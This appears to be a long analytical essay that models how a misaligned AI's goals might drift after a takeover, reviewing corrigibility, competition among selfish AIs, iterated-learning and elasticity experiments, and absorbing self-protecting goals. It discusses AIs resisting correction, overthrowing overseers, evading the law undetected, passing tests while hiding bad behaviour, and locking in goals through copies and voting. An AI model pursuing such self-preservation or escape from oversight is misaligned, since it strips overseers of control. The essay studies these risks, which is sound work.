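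Carlsmith's argument is about the goals that training first produces. For human text to act as an attractor, later changes would also have to bring goals back towards it. Relevant evidence comes from experiments on iterated learning, in which models learn from other models' output, and on elasticity, the tendency of a retrained model to return to its earlier behaviour. After a takeover, the pull would probably depend on what the AI chose to learn from. If it trained its successors mainly on writing by other AIs, the influence of human text might fade. Even a strong pull towards human writing might not be a pull towards kindness, since people have also written approvingly of conquest and slavery.

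### Moral reflection

A more hopeful candidate for the attractor is the "higher goal" in Forethought's claim C. If some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, better reasoners should discover more of them, just as better mathematicians prove more theorems. AIs that began with very different goals would then converge, and they might agree that killing everyone is wrong. On this view, an AI would become safer as it thought more about its goals.

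The argument works only if there are moral truths, intelligence leads an AI to them, and an AI that knows them acts on them. The third condition is the easiest to doubt. Carlsmith makes a similar point about concepts when he mentions the genie who knows what you want but doesn't care. An AI that wants paperclips could conclude that killing people is wrong and treat this as a fact with no bearing on how many paperclips it should make. It would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result.

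A defender can answer that real systems may not separate their goals from their reasoning so neatly. Forethought's point that learning may shift an AI's values suggests an AI could come to want something new without first deciding to. But this shows only that reflection can change goals, not that the changes lead towards moral truth.

Convergence could also be bad for humans. Reflective AIs might all conclude that humans had enslaved them and deserved to lose power. If there are no moral truths, reflection could still make each AI's goals more consistent, but the result would depend on its starting goals. For example, a paperclip-maker might become a more careful and coherent paperclip-maker. In the model, each AI would then have its own μ. For the AI in the example, μ might lie close to goal 3, where the chance of reaching human-compatible goals is poor.

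### The goals that competition favours

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that further their own spread with little regard for humans. Natural selection can act on any systems that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, even if they have no genes, and Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions. Companies will give their agents different goals and limits. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a strictly law-abiding agent has, plus a few more, so it will tend to do better. Firms that see it succeed will copy it. As people hand over more decisions, AIs will also design more of the next generation.

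Hendrycks thinks this could happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. Millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. He expects the AIs that their designers constrain least to improve fastest and drift furthest from what the designers intended. He calls the scenario speculative and far from certain, but if it is right, competition is an attractor far from the human-compatible region.

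Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection can be more or less Darwinian. Wolves evolved without anyone planning the result, but people bred dogs for traits they wanted. There is less reason to expect selfish creatures when intelligent planners direct more of the process, and even companies in a ruthless market might select for docile and obedient AIs. The disagreement is about who does the selecting, since Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He thinks this mechanism has better support than the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to survive and dominate because doing so helps with almost every goal.

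The domestication argument is much less reassuring once an AI has taken power, because humans no longer direct the selection. If a single AI controls everything, it can direct the development of its successors as people directed the breeding of dogs, but it would select for obedience to its own goals. If several AIs share power and compete, there may be nobody above them to direct the process, and Hendrycks's argument applies more fully.

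The strength of competition's pull away from sparing humans depends on how much growth AIs would lose by sparing them. If one family of AIs lost a billionth of its growth in every generation, after a million generations it would still be 99.9 percent as large as a rival that did nothing for humans, so the pull would be extremely weak. An early delay could matter much more. If the AIs' industries doubled in size every month, a family that waited one month to give people time to reach safety would be half as large as its rival for as long as that growth lasted. Greenblatt's low estimates of both the lost growth and the delay are therefore reassuring about slow competition between established powers, but less so about a race to become one.

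### A basin of corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that this property reinforces itself. Most agents would want successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted idea of what its overseer wants would tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI would instead want successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one. If developers came close enough to corrigibility, later generations of AI would therefore move closer to it.

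Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the ravine, so developers need to build AIs whose likely successors stay inside.

Harms (2024) similarly claims in *0. CAST* that an almost-corrigible AI should help its developers make it more corrigible. He bases this on the fact that most goals give an AI a reason to protect them from change. Corrigibility, he argues, is almost the only useful goal that doesn't. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically when developers train an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

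Unlike the pull in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a basin's pull acts only inside it. In the eleven-state example, suppose the pull towards goal 10 acts only from goal 8 upwards, and below that the AI moves at random. Once the AI has wandered into the basin, it tends to stay, and in the long run it spends 29 percent of its time at goal 10. But from goal 3 it still needs 73 steps on average to reach goal 10, not many fewer than the 98 in the plain random walk. In 100 dimensions, an AI outside the basin might have almost no chance of finding it. The pull also depends on an overseer to whom the AI defers, and an AI that has overthrown its overseers has presumably left the basin. Corrigibility is therefore a better reason to expect that developers can prevent a takeover than that an AI will become safe after one.

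Gillen doubts that the pull toward corrigibility works even before a takeover. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he argues that what looks like a pull is mostly the ordinary engineering cycle of testing, finding the cause of a failure and fixing it. That cycle stops working when tests no longer reveal the remaining problems. His example is a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, though its builders can test it only in a lake. They will soon fix the leaks, but no lake test will show how rusted bolts behave in a storm. The storm represents the situation of an AI that has worked on many large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Such an AI might discover desires it never had a chance to act on, or drop habits that had made it look obedient.

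Gillen adds that retraining can make matters worse, because it may teach the AI to pass the tests without removing the cause of the bad behaviour, and the evidence is then lost. The AI itself can help only so much, since it is also guessing what it will want later. He is nearly certain that corrigibility would not survive this process, though he admits that such estimates are hard to make without bias. He also reports some success in persuading Harms.

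A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice its motives starting to change and warn its developers while it still wanted their help. People often take years to drop a habit after they stop endorsing it, and people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen agreed that an AI could give such a warning if the change were gradual. But he expects many changes to be quick once an AI turns its attention to the right question, and an AI that can improve itself has more ways to act on what it finds than a person trying to break a habit. How much protection the basin gives therefore depends partly on the speed of change, since slower change gives developers more time to respond.

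### Whether many dimensions make an attractor unlikely

A more general objection to every candidate is that a point is a stable attractor only if goals return to it after drifting along any dimension, and there may be a million dimensions. If each dimension independently has a 99 percent chance of pulling inwards, the chance that they all do is 37 percent with 100 dimensions and 0.004 percent with 1,000.

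If small deviations from a point grow in even one direction, the point is not an attractor. A deviation that grows by 1 percent per step in that direction is a hundred times as large after about 460 steps, however strongly the goals are pulled back in other directions.

The usual reply is that the dimensions aren't independent. By the same calculation, valleys would hardly exist, because the ground would have to rise in every one of infinitely many directions from the lowest point. Valleys are common because the same geological processes shape the ground on every side. Training a network is similar, because a single rule adjusts millions of parameters at once to reduce the error. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could also provide a common force, since it would have the same reason to correct a deviation in any direction. Another version of the reply is that an AI is likely to make changes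 in far fewer directions than are possible, because most possible changes would only damage it.

A common force acting on an AI's goals makes it plausible that they have some attractor, but the attractor is unlikely to match the goals people want unless something makes the two coincide. Training can push an AI towards low error because developers can measure error. They have no comparable measure of corrigibility or concern for human life that would distinguish an AI with these motives from one that acts the same way for other reasons.

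Change can also affect the AI's own efforts to stay as it is. In an online debate about corrigibility, one critic imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants. It learns how much she loves her best friend and gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything unless she ever tries to hurt her friend. No single thought looks like an error to the AI, but by the end it is no longer fully corrigible, and it wouldn't want anyone to undo the change. The critic admitted that this was only a made-up story, but thought the case for a broad basin rested on similar stories.

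A defender replied that goal stability is a skill and that a more intelligent AI should be better at it, just as an adult is better than a toddler at avoiding buttons that would scramble their brain. The critic answered that what matters is whether an AI becomes smart enough to keep its goals stable before it becomes smart enough to be dangerous if they drift. If an AI is already misaligned and in power, the defender's answer is bad for humans, because an AI that is better at correcting deviations will hold more closely to the goals it already has. In the model, those goals become the attractor.

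## Experiments on what language models drift back to

Nobody has watched a powerful AI's goals change over many generations. Researchers have run smaller experiments in which language models rewrite or learn from one another's output, or in which further training undoes earlier training. These experiments can show whether an attractor exists and roughly where it lies, but only for the properties they measure, mostly the tone and grammar of text and how safely a model responds to requests.

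### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output, as children learn a language from parents who learned it from their own parents. The theory treats every learner as Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates those probabilities on the data it sees.

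Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that a chain of learners with the same prior converges to that prior if each learner samples from its beliefs. Sampling means that a learner who gives a hypothesis a 30 percent probability adopts it 30 percent of the time. Over many generations, the chance that a learner holds a hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

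To see why, suppose one learner draws a hypothesis at random from the prior and uses it to produce some data. The next learner sees only the data, uses the prior to calculate the probability of each hypothesis given those data, and draws a new hypothesis with those probabilities. The new hypothesis has the same overall distribution as the old one, so a chain that follows the prior keeps following it. A chain that starts from another distribution eventually converges to the prior if every hypothesis has some chance of leading to every other.

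A coin shows how fast this happens. Each learner sees n flips, forms a belief about the coin's chance of heads, samples a value h from that belief, and flips a coin with that chance n times for the next learner. The prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails, so its mean is a/(a + b). A learner who then sees k heads has a new mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n). Since k is n × h on average, subtracting the prior mean gives

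expected new distance from the prior mean = n/(n + a + b) × old distance

The distance halves each generation when a + b = n. With a = b = 5 and ten flips, a chain that starts at 0.9 has expected values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 in the next three generations. With a thousand flips and the same prior, halving the distance takes about 70 generations. More data slows the return but doesn't change where the chain ends up. The average distance shrinks just as it does in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, with θ close to (a + b)/n when n is large. *Words as alleles* shows that this kind of learning is equivalent to a standard model of genetic drift. Without a prior, chance would eventually leave only heads or only tails.

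A chain can also return to its prior without spending much time near the prior's mean. If a and b are both 0.1, the mean is 0.5, but the chain spends about three quarters of its time within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, found a pattern like this in GPT-4. They showed the model ten coin flips, asked how often the coin would come up heads, and used the answer to generate the next ten flips. The chains started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and over 12 rounds most answers moved close to 0 or 1. People have a similar tendency. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, found that even a weak preference for regular patterns can produce a regular language after enough generations. If AIs' concern for humans drifted the way these estimates did, the average could be moderate even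 though some lines of AIs cared a great deal and others didn't care at all.

### When the prior does not decide the outcome

The theorem depends on sampling. Suppose the prior gives hypothesis A 60 percent and hypothesis B 40 percent, and each learner sees one clue that points to its teacher's hypothesis 90 percent of the time. Learners who sample will hold A 60 percent of the time in the long run. Learners who adopt the more probable hypothesis will always follow the clue, so the prior has no effect and they hold A half of the time. If the clue is right only 55 percent of the time, these same learners ignore it and always hold A. For them, a mild preference in the prior can disappear or become total, depending on how reliable the clue is.

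Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how often they choose less likely words. Zhu and Griffiths set it to 1, which most closely matches the sampling that the theorem assumes. Most experiments with chains of models use a lower temperature, so the models choose the most likely word more often and the theorem describes them less well.

The theorem also assumes one teacher per learner. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that the link between the prior and the outcome becomes less direct when learners have several teachers. If learners can also observe the things they are learning to talk about, the languages they end up with depend on those things as well as on the prior. So if an AI trained its successors partly on its own observations of people, they could end up with different goals than if it trained them only on its predecessors'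 writing.

### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) tested how texts change as they pass repeatedly through a language model, using six different models. Each chain started from one of 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. A model received the text with an instruction, and its output went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. There were five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, or 1,800 in total.

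One chain began with an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship, but calmly. After 50 rounds of continuing the text, it had become a loving tribute to a friend who had died.

Perez and colleagues scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each combination of model, instruction and score, they fitted a straight line:

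final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1, differences between the starting texts remain unchanged, and if s is 0, the final value doesn't depend on the initial value. The attractor is the value the line maps to itself, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. A strength of 0.9 means a tenth of the initial difference remains after 50 steps. If the difference shrinks at a constant rate, as in the coin example, it halves about every 15 steps.

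All 72 fitted lines had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and in most cases toxicity quickly fell to near zero. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

The effect of the instruction makes sense if the text is treated like the data in the coin example. A model that has to preserve the meaning must stay close to the text it received, as a learner who sees a thousand flips stays close to the data. With more freedom, the model relies more on its own habits. In a further experiment, Perez and colleagues asked Llama3-8B to make changes ranging from very minor to radical, and more freedom again produced a stronger pull on everything except length. If goals work the same way, an AI that described its goal precisely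 to its successor would preserve more of that goal than one that asked the successor to continue its work in the same spirit.

The straight-line method has a weakness as a test for mean reversion, because a random walk between two limits also ends up independent of its starting point. The toxicity results are better evidence of mean reversion, since a random walk would have spread the scores out instead of gathering them near zero. A single attractor is also not always a good description. For both Llama3 models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so the fitted attractor could fall between them, where there were few texts.

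A model's behaviour after one step can also be a poor guide to its behaviour after many. When the models wrote new texts inspired by old ones, Mistral-7B's output was at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Developers who wanted low toxicity and tested each model for only one step would have picked the worse model for a long chain.

### Ten generations of self-training

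In the telephone game, only text passed from one model to the next, and the models themselves never changed. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained the model in every generation. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on them. That copy then wrote the passages for the next generation. They ran each condition five times, for ten generations each time.

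The language became simpler and more regular. By the tenth generation, the LLaMA-2 chains used 43 percent fewer irregular English verb forms and wrote sentences such as "The children swimmed across the lake last summer." Rare sentence patterns disappeared before common ones.

The runs also grew more alike. Guo and colleagues measured how much the text differed between runs on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, and the difference fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Part of that fall may simply be because the vocabulary in use halved over the same period, since texts with fewer rare words have fewer ways to differ by chance.

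Chains with different starting points give better evidence of an attractor. Guo and colleagues scored how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. Chains that began with ordinary text rose from 0.41 to 0.47, then fell to 0.31, while those that began with artificially regular text went from 0.52 to 0.33. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. The early rise also shows that the path to an attractor need not be direct, since someone who saw only the first three generations would have expected the score to keep rising.

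The changes shrank by about 16 percent per generation, a half-life of just under four generations. By that estimate, about a sixth of the total change was still to come when the experiment ended.

### What a fresh start builds in

The experiment's design partly guarantees this convergence. Guo and colleagues trained every learner from the same base model, so all the learners had the same biases, just as all the learners in the theorem have the same prior. They chose this design to match the theorem and to separate the effect of the data from changes that build up in the model. They describe the link to the theorem as a structural correspondence, not a proof, because nobody has established when this kind of training approximates Bayesian sampling.

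In the coin example, the fresh start is the Beta(5, 5) prior that every learner brings to its ten flips. Suppose each learner instead used its predecessor's final beliefs as its prior, and the chain began with beliefs equivalent to having seen nine heads and one tail. The expected value would stay at 0.9, with no pull back toward the original prior. Each new set of ten flips would also count for less, because the learner would add it to a growing store of earlier flips, so the chain would settle at a value near 0.9 that depended on chance.

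A company that trains every new model from scratch on human text is closer to the first case, and an AI that keeps modifying itself is closer to the second. A misaligned AI in power could build its successors either way. If it always started from the same base model, its successors might keep returning to similar goals. This source of mean reversion would be gone if it made each successor by modifying the last one.

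Even with a fresh start, the chain doesn't simply return to the base model's behaviour. LLaMA-2's first output used regular verb forms 64 percent of the time in the researchers' test set, rising to 87 percent by the tenth generation. Repetition amplified an initially slight bias, probably partly because of the temperature of 0.8, which makes rare words rarer. Mostly kind responses from a base model would therefore not prove that its chain had a kind attractor.

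Guo and colleagues also held a chain away from its attractor in one condition by filtering each generation. Another model scored the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them, and the researchers kept only the best 70 percent. After ten generations, the score for systematic structure was 0.48, compared with 0.31 without a filter. Keeping a random 70 percent gave 0.33, so the difference came from the selection rather than the smaller amount of data. Checking each generation can therefore work against a pull, but this check needed a standard for judging the text, and developers lack such a standard for goals.

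### Elasticity

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pre-training), then use far smaller datasets to make it helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the model tends to go back to its pre-trained behaviour when later training disturbs it. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, meaning that a pre-trained model is hard to change, and rebound, meaning that a model returns to its pre-trained behaviour faster the further training has moved it away.

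To test resistance, they saved three snapshots of a model during safety training or similar fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They then trained a later snapshot on text written by an earlier one, which moves it back towards the pre-trained model, and compared this with training the earlier snapshot on the later one's text. Moving back gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots. The gaps varied widely, from 0.1719 against 0.1721 to 0.2268 against 0.3229. The two tasks use different texts, so some of the gap might arise only because earlier snapshots write more predictable text.

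To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models with more good training started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. Larger models, in a range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and models with more pre-training dropped faster at first and then levelled off more.

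Mean reversion predicts a fast drop that slows down. However, the bad examples were pushing the models in the same direction as the supposed pull, so the two effects are hard to separate. The better models also ended up lower, which is odd because in the simple mean-reverting model every gap shrinks by the same proportion, so goals that start further from the attractor stay further from it on average. Two models with the same safety score must therefore have differed in some other way that affected their later drift. A model of drift that tracked only the score would leave out that difference, and so would not be a Markov process.

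Ji and colleagues explain elasticity through data compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a good compressor gives short codes to what it expects. A model has limited capacity, so when new data arrive, it can keep its average code short by giving up a little accuracy on the largest dataset and much more on a small one. Under the assumptions of their theorem,

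size of a dataset × change in how well the model fits it

is about the same for every dataset. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes about 10,000 times as much.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. They also say they have not systematically tested elasticity across all of pre-training and alignment.

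### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Later work looked for the pull in training unrelated to safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They chose the examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got past each model's safety training.

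| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients also left both models closer to their pre-trained versions, and further from their safety-trained ones, than the examples with middle-sized gradients did. This is stronger evidence for elasticity than the rebound test, because harmless examples do not directly teach a model to be unsafe.

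The direction of the changes gives weaker support. Bach and colleagues checked whether the examples with the largest gradients pushed the model back towards its pre-trained version. They found a modest tendency in some of the final layers, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, and none in the middle layers. Many of these examples were questions with very short answers, while the safety-trained models tended to write long ones. Some of the movement towards the pre-trained model may therefore have been a return to shorter answers, which weakened safety as a side effect. Their method of leaving such examples out works whether or not this explanation is right.

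### From text to goals

None of these experiments measured the goals of an autonomous agent. Writing "swimmed" is not a change in a model's goals, and the toxicity score in the telephone game measures rude language, so it could rate a politely worded plan to kill people as harmless. The results show that repeated learning and retraining can produce mean reversion in language models, but not whether goals would revert in the same way or how fast.

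If goals moved at the rate that Guo and colleagues estimated, ten successors would cover about 83 percent of the distance to an attractor. In the eleven-state example, an AI that started at goal 3 would on average end up near goal 9 if the attractor were at goal 10, and near goal 0.5 if it were at goal 0. These figures ignore the rule that goals move one whole place at a time. With one successor every thirty years, humans might be extinct before a favourable attractor had helped them.

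The experiments give mixed evidence about where the attractor would be. In the telephone game, the models stayed the same, and hostile texts became friendly as they moved towards the models' trained habits. When Ji and colleagues and Bach and colleagues retrained models, the retraining weakened some of those habits and the models became less safe. An AI that kept its goal in written instructions for unchanged copies of itself would resemble the models in the telephone game, while one that rewrote its own parameters would resemble the retrained models.

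Pre-training is neither human-compatible nor hostile in itself, since human writing ranges from kind to cruel. Elasticity makes models less safe in the experiments because the researchers started with models that fine-tuning had made safer than their pre-trained versions. The compression argument would also apply if the smaller dataset were the harmful one. If a late stage of training had given an AI a dangerous goal, further disturbances might wear that goal away too. This would be most likely if the late stage was small compared with pre-training, since the theorem implies that the pull back towards pre-training weakens as the later data grow. The AI could still end up with another goal that is bad for humans, or with no stable goal at all.

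In these experiments, the researchers also chose the instructions, the training data and the starting point of every generation, and no model checked whether the next one still had its habits. An AI in power would make those choices itself and could check its successors.

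## Absorbing states: goals that protect themselves from change

An AI that checks its successors could discard every one whose goals differ from its own. If it never made a mistake, its goals would stop changing. In absorbing-state models of this possibility, goals drift until the AI reaches one that it keeps permanently. People's chances of a good outcome then depend on which goal that is.

### Absorbing chains

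*Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter by Charles Grinstead and Laurie Snell on LibreTexts, defines a Markov chain as absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every other state, perhaps in several steps. The other states are called transient.

An absorbing chain with finitely many states is certain to end in an absorbing one. In the eleven-state row with both ends absorbing, an AI that starts from any goal in between has at least a 1 in 16 chance of reaching an end within five steps. Its chance of still drifting after 500 steps is therefore at most (15/16)^100, or about 0.2 percent, and approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

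To find out where a chain ends, Grinstead and Snell use matrices. Their example is a man who wanders at random between his home and a bar four blocks away, and stays at whichever he reaches first. The same numbers describe a row of five goals, 0 to 4, in which both ends are absorbing:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 0 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Goal 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
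| Goal 3 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The first three columns form a matrix Q, which holds the chances of moving between transient goals. The last two form a matrix R, which holds the chances of moving into an absorbing goal. Multiplying Q by itself k times gives the chances of being at each transient goal after k steps. Adding these up over all k gives the average number of steps that the AI spends at each goal before it gets stuck:

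N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ... = (I − Q)^(−1)

Here I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting position, and N is the fundamental matrix. The sum works like the ordinary series 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1 − q). The chances of ending in each absorbing goal are then

B = NR

because the AI can enter an absorbing goal only from a goal next to it. For example, an AI that starts at goal 1 spends 1.5 steps there on average, and each of those steps has a one-half chance of taking it to goal 0, so it ends at goal 0 with probability 1.5 × ½, or 75 percent.

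| Start | Steps at 1 | Steps at 2 | Steps at 3 | Total steps | Ends at 0 | Ends at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Goal 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Goal 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 25% | 75% |

With two absorbing goals, an AI's first goal permanently affects where it is likely to end up. An AI that starts two places further along is three times as likely to end at goal 4. In the bounded random walk and in mean reversion, the first goal eventually has no influence on where the AI's goals are.

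### The eleven-state example as gambler's ruin

The eleven-state row with both ends absorbing is the gambler's ruin problem. A gambler starts with 3 dollars and bets one dollar at a time until she has 10 dollars or nothing.

If up and down steps are equally likely, the AI's average position across runs stays at 3, where it started. Every run ends at either 0, the self-protecting goal, or 10, the human-compatible goal. The final positions can average 3 only if 30 percent of runs end at 10 and the other 70 percent end at 0.

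The average number of steps f(x) from goal x satisfies

f(x) = 1 + ½ × f(x − 1) + ½ × f(x + 1)

and is 0 at both ends. The solution is x × (10 − x), which gives 3 × 7 = 21 steps from goal 3.

A bias in the steps changes these odds a great deal. Let p be the chance of a step up and q the chance of a step down. The average position now drifts, but the average of (q/p)^position stays the same. If 60 percent of steps go down, q/p is 1.5, and the average starts at 1.5³ = 3.375. At the end it must be a mixture of 1.5^0 = 1 and 1.5^10 ≈ 57.7, which gives

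share ending at 10 = (1.5³ − 1) / (1.5^10 − 1) ≈ 4.2%

| Steps that go towards 10 | Ends at 10 | Ends at 0 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2% | 95.8% | about 13 |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 21 |
| 60% | 72% | 28% | about 21 |

Bias matters even more if each step is small compared with the distance to cover. On a row of 101 goals with a start at 30, an unbiased AI still has a 30 percent chance of ending at the top. A bias of 51 to 49 towards the bottom cuts this to 4.3 percent, about the same as a 60 to 40 bias on the short row. With a 60 to 40 bias, the chance on the long row is about 5 in 10^13. Predicting the outcome therefore requires a very precise measurement of the bias, because a bias too small to notice over a few steps can determine where the goals end.

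A deadline favours the closer absorbing goal. Within ten steps, an unbiased AI on the short row has a 34 percent chance of reaching goal 0 and a 2 percent chance of reaching goal 10. In the remaining runs, it is still drifting.

### Which goals absorb

If goal 0 is the only absorbing goal and the top end works as in the random walk, every run ends at goal 0, after 54 steps on average. Thirty percent of runs visit goal 10 first. Those runs spend an average of 20 steps there, but in about ten stays of two steps each, and people would have to live through the periods in between, when the AI has other goals. The chance of a lasting good outcome is therefore zero, even though the hitting probability for goal 10 is 30 percent. If only goal 10 absorbs, every run ends there, after 98 steps on average, as in the random walk, though 70 percent of runs visit goal 0 first.

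An absorbing goal can also prevent an AI from reaching the goals beyond it. Suppose that goals 0, 6 and 10 all protect themselves. An AI that starts at goal 3 then ends at goal 0 half the time and at goal 6 half the time, and it never reaches goal 10. In a goal space with more dimensions, the AI could go around goal 6, but if many self-protecting goals were near the start, most runs would still end at one of them early.

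The row could also have no upper end. In LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, this corresponds to a gambler with an infinitely rich opponent, where the game stops only if she loses everything. An unbiased walk is still certain to end at 0. If the steps favour the gambler, however, she may never go broke, and lecture notes by Sigman (2009) give the chance of that as 1 − (q/p)^i for a start at i. For a walk that starts at goal 3 and steps up 60 percent of the time, that chance is about 70 percent. An AI that escapes the self-protecting goal in this way is not safe for people, because its goals keep moving up past goal 10.

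### Why an AI might protect its goal

The usual reason for expecting absorbing goals is Omohundro's argument that a book lover would resist being altered to enjoy burning books. According to the summary in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it, so a rational system should never turn itself into one with a different goal.

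Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016. They showed that an agent keeps its goal if it foresees what each self-modification would lead to and judges those futures by its present goal. The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action and knows its environment perfectly. Tětek and colleagues think no agent in a complex environment is likely to meet either assumption.

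The argument applies to almost any goal. An AI at goal 3 has as much reason to protect goal 3 as an AI at goal 0 has to protect goal 0. If the AI at goal 3 could do so from the start, it would never move, and its chance of becoming compatible with human life would be zero. The 30 percent in the example depends on assuming that an AI protects its goal only at the two ends. That could be true if some goals, such as very simple ones, are easier to protect than others, but Omohundro's argument alone doesn't establish it.

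A different version of the example drops this assumption. The AI drifts at random along the row, and before every step there is a fixed chance that it learns to protect its goals and freezes whichever one it has. The AI ends up frozen at goal 10 about 7 percent of the time if that chance is 1 percent, but about 1.5 percent of the time if it is 10 percent, because it then usually freezes before it has gone far. For a misaligned AI, learning to protect its goals early is therefore worse for people than learning it late.

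An AI might also accept some changes. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip-maker that expects training to turn it into a maker of blue paperclips. The later version would have to spend some resources on paint, but it would still make paperclips, so the present version would much rather see it in power than an unrelated AI. The losses from such changes can compound. If each change preserved 99 percent of what the AI valued just before it, a hundred changes might preserve only 37 percent of what it valued at first. An AI that foresaw the whole series would have a reason to object to the first change, while one that looked only one change ahead would not.

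Researchers have observed some current language models acting to keep their goals from being changed, though not consistently.

### Copies and majority votes

To keep a goal, an agent needs the means as well as the desire. Forethought describes several tools that a long-lived institution could use to preserve its goals, and a misaligned AI in power could use most of them too.

The simplest is to keep several copies of the goal and go by the majority. Suppose that eleven copies of an AI each judge a question wrongly 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong at once:

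462 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^5 + 330 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^4 + ... ≈ 0.03%

The first term covers the case where exactly six copies are wrong, the second covers exactly seven, and so on. There are 462 ways to choose the six wrong copies and 330 ways to choose the seven.

An AI that held 10,000 such votes would still have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. With 21 copies, that chance falls to about 1.3 percent. Each added copy cuts the error rate by roughly the same factor, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of votes. This result goes back to John von Neumann's work in 1952, and Forethought uses it to argue that computers could run for extremely long times with almost no hardware errors. If the task is only to store or send data, some codes are more efficient than plain copying.

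These methods assume that errors are mostly independent. Forethought's counterexample is a meteor that destroys a computer and every copy on it, which is why an institution would also spread its copies across the world. Spreading them out doesn't prevent errors of judgement that all the copies share. If the same flaw misleads every copy 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong at least 1 percent of the time, however many copies there are. Voting can even make errors more frequent. If each of eleven copies is independently wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 75 percent of the time.

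Copies of one AI have the same parameters, so they are likely to share many flaws. Voting among them therefore protects well against random drift but poorly against a steady push that affects every copy. Forethought suggests giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, or telling each about a situation in a different order, and then letting them discuss it. This would make their errors more independent, but different experiences could also shift their goals in different directions.

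### Resets and supervision

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent an AI's goals from changing when the AI correctly processes something new. To address such changes, Forethought proposes resets. A digital mind can return to an earlier version of itself as often as it likes, which removes any drift since then.

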